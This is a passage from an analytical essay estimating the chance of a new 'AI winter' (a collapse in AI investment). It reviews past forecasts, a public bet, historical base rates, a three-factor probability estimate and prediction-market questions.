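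In a follow-up that October, *AI winter - update*, Piekniewski called hype "a lagging indicator" to explain why the main neural-network conference had just sold out in minutes. That may be true, but it means the forecast was compatible with both a booming conference and an empty one. The follow-up also mentioned that AI had still not solved Montezuma's Revenge, a video game that researchers used as a test, but three days later Piekniewski added a note that OpenAI had solved it.

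The fear was still around a year later. *AI Winter Sets In*, a 2019 Halloween item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, treated the investment boom as part of the danger. Venture funds had put $9.3 billion into AI startups in 2018, over 70% more than the year before, and enthusiasm for even modest advances drove the spending.

In December 2019 a blogger named McCluskey gave probabilities, which the other writers had not done. *Another AI winter* asks whether AI as a whole would decline over the next five years or so, and puts 10% on a clear yes, 40% on a clear no and 50% on an ambiguous answer. Corporate investment rose from $103.27 billion in 2019 to $253.02 billion in 2024. Comparing those two years gives a clear no, though someone who looked only at 2021 to 2023 might call the answer ambiguous. Either way, McCluskey had put 90% on outcomes other than a clear yes. The same post called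 self-driving cars "close to a takeoff", which was several years too early.

(The post also shows how the record of predictions gets distorted. It first reported that the economist Robin Hanson had predicted a 20% cut in DeepMind's staff within a year. Hanson replied in the comments that this was a question offered to other forecasters, not a prediction.)

### The 2023 exchange

In March 2023 Erich Grunewald wrote *The Prospect of an AI Winter* in reply to a Twitter thread in which William Eden had forecast one. Eden gave three reasons. AI was too unreliable, because most of the economic value was in work that needed better than 99% accuracy. It wouldn't get much better, because the world's computing power would probably grow no more than another hundredfold. And it wouldn't be very profitable, because a ChatGPT query cost three to five times as much as a web search.

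Grunewald put the chance of an AI winter by 2030 at 5%, defining a winter as a fall of at least half in annual global AI investment. Spread evenly over the period, that is about 0.7% a year.

Grunewald has been right so far about investment, which more than doubled between 2023 and 2025, and Eden was wrong that AI wouldn't get much better. But Eden did better on profits. Grunewald expected ChatGPT and many similar products to be profitable within one or two years, and more than three years later OpenAI was still losing more than it earned. Investors kept paying anyway. Grunewald also said Character.AI might be overhyped, and argued that there wouldn't be a winter if such companies failed because more general AI products had made them obsolete. In October 2026 Character.AI announced that it had filed for bankruptcy protection, and blamed legal, regulatory and operational problems.

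The 5% forecast nearly failed in its first year. Corporate investment in 2023 was 44% below its 2021 peak, and a further drop of $21 billion would have met Grunewald's definition. Private investment fell 28%, well short of the threshold. A near miss within months is reason to wonder whether 5% was too low, even if nothing has gone wrong since.

### The warnings of August 2025

In late August 2025 a Bloomberg columnist asked whether the AI winter was "finally upon us", and The Telegraph announced that the next one was coming. Kahn traces the talk to Sam Altman of OpenAI telling reporters that some AI startups were grossly overvalued, and to MIT researchers publishing their claim that 95% of companies' AI pilots produced no return. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Is there an AI Winter coming?*, from that October, adds disappointment with OpenAI's newest model, GPT-5, and a Bank of England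 warning about a bubble.

Neither headline gave a probability, and both predictions held up badly over the following year. Corporate investment in 2025 was more than double the 2024 total, and AI agents got far better at the paid freelance work in the Remote Labor Index. AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026, but anyone who had acted on the headlines a year earlier would have missed most of the rise in between.

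Kahn was more careful and made no forecast. He thought the biggest difference from the first winter was that private investors, rather than governments, were paying for the boom. He also thought that what happened to Lisp machines could happen again. If small models could do most of what large ones did, companies might not need their enormous data centers. So far, companies have kept building these data centers.

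### A bet that measured the wrong thing

In May 2025 two members of an online forum, Remmelt and Marcus (a trader, not the critic Gary Marcus), bet on whether the AI market would crash by the end of 2026. Remmelt would pay $5,000 if it didn't, and Marcus would pay $25,000 if it did. Those stakes are fair if the chance of a crash is 5,000 / 30,000, or 16.7%. Remmelt put the chance at about 25%, and Marcus put it at about 4%.

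According to *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, at least two of these three things had to happen:

- OpenAI's annual revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's annual revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million.
- Nvidia's data-center revenue is below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026.

OpenAI's revenue was $13.1 billion in 2025, so it would have had to fall by 88% to meet the first condition. A commenter on *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* worked out that by early 2026 both laboratories had almost certainly already earned more than the full-year thresholds. Marcus asked for payment on the bet.

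Remmelt lost, but all three of the bet's conditions concern sales, so the result is only weak evidence about whether investment would collapse. Remmelt had thought that in the most likely crash, investors would withdraw while customers mostly kept paying for their subscriptions. If investment in AI companies had halved in 2026 and subscriptions had held up, Marcus would probably still have won. Remmelt's forecast in *If AI is in a bubble and the bubble bursts* is more relevant and still open. It gives a 70% chance of a large reduction in AI investment and a crash in AI shares by August 2029.

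### How much the false alarms are worth

Past false alarms do not show that predictions of an AI winter will always be wrong. A rare event produces long runs of false alarms whether its yearly probability is 1% or 5%. Someone who predicted "no winter this year" every year from 1980 would have been right seven times in a row before being wrong in 1987.

Warnings of an AI winter don't seem to cluster before downturns, which makes them less informative. Writers predicted a winter in 2018, when investment was about to quadruple, and again in 2023, when it was about to recover from a slump. If warnings appear in both good years and bad, neither a new warning nor the failure of an old one should change the estimate much. Drew McDermott came closest to predicting the last winter, in 1984, but he thought his worst case was unlikely.

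### The base rate

A base rate is how often something has happened in comparable past periods. The simplest way to turn it into a forecast is to assume that a winter is equally likely to begin in any year:

- yearly rate: λ = number of winters / number of years
- probability of at least one winter in five years: P = 1 − e^(−5λ)

AI has been a named field for 70 years, since 1956. The usual count of two winters gives a rate of λ = 2/70 = 0.0286 per year. The probability of another winter within five years is then P = 1 − e^(−5λ) = 1 − e^(−0.143) = 0.13, or 13%. If Haigh is right that the 1970s were not a winter, λ is half as large and P is 7%. Kahn counts a third winter, when interest in neural networks faded after a short boom in the late 1980s, which would raise P to 19%. Most historians treat that decline as part of the winter that began in 1987.

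These figures are probably too low for a forecast made during a boom. A winter can't begin while one is already under way, and in a quiet period like the early 2000s there isn't much to collapse. So it makes sense to count only the boom years, which are 1956 to 1974 (18 years), 1980 to 1987 (7 years), and 2012 to 2026 (14 years), for a total of 39 years.

| What to count | Winters | Years | Yearly rate | Chance in five years |
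|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years, Haigh's count | 1 | 70 | 1.4% | 7% |
| All years, usual count | 2 | 70 | 2.9% | 13% |
| All years, Kahn's count | 3 | 70 | 4.3% | 19% |
| Boom years, usual count | 2 | 39 | 5.1% | 23% |
| Last two booms only | 1 | 21 | 4.8% | 21% |
| 1956–1987 and 2012–2026 | 1 | 45 | 2.2% | 11% |

The last two rows both use Haigh's count but differ on whether to include the early decades. The reason to exclude them is that a single government agency paid for most of the research, so private investment could not have collapsed. Excluding them gives 21%. But if there was no winter in the 1970s, then AI went 31 years before its first one, and dropping most of those years discards evidence that winters are rare. Including them gives 11%. Both choices are reasonable, but excluding the early decades roughly doubles the estimate.

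### Why the base rate is weak

Counting one more or one fewer past winter would change the estimate a great deal. Over the 39 boom years, counting one winter gives a probability of 12%, counting two gives 23% and counting three gives 32%.

A 95% confidence interval shows the same problem more formally. If the true rate produced an average of 7.2 winters in 39 years, there would still be a 2.5% chance of seeing two or fewer. If it produced an average of only 0.24, there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing two or more. Those limits correspond to five-year probabilities of 60% and 3%, so the data are compatible with both a small chance of another winter and a better-than-even one.

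More detailed recent data don't help much in estimating the probability. Private investment in AI has not halved in any of the 12 years since 2013, but even if the chance of a halving were 22% a year, 12 years without one would happen about one time in 20.

The constant rate is also an assumption. It means a boom is as likely to end in its fourteenth year as in its first. The risk might instead rise as debts accumulate, or fall as more people come to depend on the technology. There have been at most two completed booms, which is too few to tell which is true.

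Finally, historians didn't identify the earlier winters by the definition used here, which requires private investment plus capital expenditure to stay at or below half its peak for three years while research shrinks. There are no worldwide spending figures for the 1980s, so even the winter that began in 1987 might not qualify. If it didn't, the base rate would be zero winters in 70 years. This possibility is a reason to prefer the lower percentages in the table.

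### Adjusting for the present

The definition has three parts, which are easier to judge separately than together. The probabilities below are judgments, and others could reasonably choose different ones.

A reasonable guess is a 25% chance that the four largest AI spenders will halve their combined spending at some point before the end of 2031. The risk is higher than in an ordinary year because spending has grown so fast that merely returning to 2025 levels would cut their total by nearly half, some of them now spend more than they take in, interest rates are high, and OpenAI is behind its own revenue target. But the largest companies have signed commitments they can't easily escape, and Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 12 times what it had been a year earlier. The models are also still improving quickly, unlike expert systems in 1987. The sell-off of autumn 2026 raises the estimate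 only a little because it has not yet led to clear cuts in spending.

**Does it stay down for three years?** The probability is roughly 50%. The two precedents differ. Private investment began falling in 2022 but set a new record in 2024, helped by the arrival of ChatGPT, while the slump after 1987 lasted for at least most of a decade. A bust today would leave behind useful models and cheap computing, which should speed up a recovery. But much of the spending before the bust would have been borrowed, and lenders who lost money might not come back soon.

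**Does research shrink too?** I estimate about an 80% chance of this if the first two have happened. Companies now pay for most of the leading research, and a fall in any one measure (research posts, conference attendance or publications) would count as shrinking. But scientists in other fields would keep publishing, and governments could afford to rescue many research jobs.

Multiplying the three guesses gives 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.10, or 10%. With more optimistic guesses of 15%, 35% and 70%, the answer is just under 4%. With 40%, 60% and 90%, it is about 22%.

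This result falls within the range of the base rates, which is reassuring but not independent confirmation, because anyone who has seen the base rates will tend to choose guesses that agree with them. The calculation is more useful for finding where people disagree. Someone who thinks a winter is much more likely than 10% probably expects spending to halve, and should be able to say which companies will cut spending and why. Someone who thinks a winter is much less likely may still expect a crash, but a short one.

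The 25% in the first step is five times Grunewald's 5% for a similar event. This is partly because the boom was much smaller in 2023 and investment had already fallen far below its 2021 peak, so it had less room to fall further.

### What the prediction markets ask

Several sites let people forecast AI's prospects. Manifold users trade with play money, Polymarket users trade with real money, and Metaculus users submit probabilities without trading. The questions closest to an AI winter are Manifold's *AI bubble pops in 2026?* and *Will the AI bubble pop before 2028?*, and Polymarket's *AI bubble burst by*. Accrue's *AI bubble burst by...?* lists the rules for the Polymarket question.

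| Question | What has to happen | Chance | Date of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold, bubble pops in 2026 | The "Magnificent Seven" technology stocks fall at least 20% from their peak, sustained within a three-month period; or the Nasdaq 100 falls at least 15% within three months and major financial media explicitly attribute it to an AI bubble bursting | 25% | March 25, 2026 |
| Manifold, bubble pops before 2028 | At least three major financial news outlets describe a sustained downturn as an AI crash or similar, caused mainly by the AI sector itself. One way to qualify is for at least three leading AI companies to fall 30% or more for three months; a documented fall in AI venture funding can also count | 39% | April 19, 2026 |
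| Polymarket, burst by December 31, 2026 | At least three listed events within 90 days. They include Nvidia closing 50% below its record, a fund of chip shares closing 40% below its record, OpenAI or Anthropic declaring bankruptcy, another company acquiring OpenAI, and the rental price of an H100 chip falling to $1 or less for five days | 12% | August 23, 2026 |

None of these questions directly measures a winter, and the autumn sell-off shows how far their conditions can differ from one. The Nasdaq 100 fell by almost 20% in under two months, and news reports blamed doubts about AI, so the first question could plausibly resolve as yes even though no large company has announced that it will stop building data centers. Partly because Nvidia's chief executive had resigned over personal conduct, the company's shares fell by as much as 46%, only four percentage points short of one of Polymarket's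 conditions.

The prices also imply that a burst bubble is much more common than a winter. A 39% chance over the 20 months to the end of 2027 is about 25% a year, nearly nine times the 2.9% implied by two winters in 70 years. At that rate, the chance of a burst bubble within five years would be 77%. But the market had only 33 traders, and all three prices date from before the sell-off, so they are a poor guide to what traders think now.

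Another Manifold question, *Will humans deliberately cause an AI winter?*, stood at 24% in September 2025 for the period up to 2031. A "yes" requires significant actions intended to pause AI development and an apparent halt in the growth of capabilities for at least 12 months. Investors might still be eager to pay for AI when such a pause ended.

On Metaculus, Anthony (2018) asked forecasters to predict the value of a specially constructed "AI winter index" at the end of 2021. The 79 participants collectively predicted −0.632, and the actual value was −0.5. The forecast was an index value, not the probability of an AI winter, and the question closed in 2021.

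A more useful Metaculus question is about total annual investment in AI companies. In November 2025 the 74 forecasters expected $634 billion for 2025 and $1.89 trillion for 2032, both in 2021 dollars. The 2025 forecast was too high if the question uses Stanford HAI's total, which is roughly $490 billion after adjusting for inflation. Together, the two forecasts imply that investment will about triple in seven years. But the 2032 figure is a middle estimate, and a forecaster who sees a 90% chance of strong growth and a 10% chance of collapse would give much the same middle estimate as one who sees no chance of collapse.

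Metaculus' *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024) lists five possible outcomes and is due to be settled in 2050. In January 2025, the forecast from 220 forecasters was 14.1% for AI-Fizzle, in which progress stalls and AI falls short of expectations. A fizzle could happen without a winter if funding leveled off instead of collapsing. A winter could also come and go well before 2050 without affecting the answer.

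A better question would be whether AI spending will halve and stay down for three years, but none of these markets covers it. That question would take years to resolve, which makes it unattractive to traders who want their money back soon.

### Slow progress is not a winter

Forecasters disagree widely about how soon AI will match human experts. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Two weeks later, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate on Patel's podcast, the researcher Ege Erdil expected slower progress. He gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, would produce systems better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full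 automation was 2040.

Erdil's dates for full automation don't necessarily mean that backers will be disappointed and a winter will follow, because most of them don't need full automation to get their money back. Suppose a company spends $100 million on chips that earn $30 million a year, after running costs, for five years. It gets back $150 million whether AI replaces every expert in 2030 or in 2040.

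Grunewald, for example, held both views. A simple model in the 2023 essay gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2040, but Grunewald still put only 5% on a winter by 2030, reasoning that investors were mostly paying for tools that would speed up ordinary work. The two people who bet on a crash also illustrate this. Both expected AI to develop more gradually than the best-known short-timeline forecasts, yet one put the chance of a crash at 25% and the other at 4%. They disagreed about whether AI companies could make money, and hardly at all about how fast the technology would develop.

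Nor does fast progress rule a winter out. Grunewald noted that investment could halve and transformative AI could still arrive within five years.

Timelines affect the risk of an AI winter mainly through the prices investors have already paid. If the company in the example had spent $200 million on the same chips because it expected them to earn $60 million a year, earning $30 million a year would leave it with a $50 million loss, even though the chips worked and customers were paying. An investor who shares Erdil's view and pays accordingly has little to fear from slow progress. The risk comes from investors who have paid prices based on Patel's timeline and then see progress at the pace Erdil expects. Expectations can also change quickly. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away.
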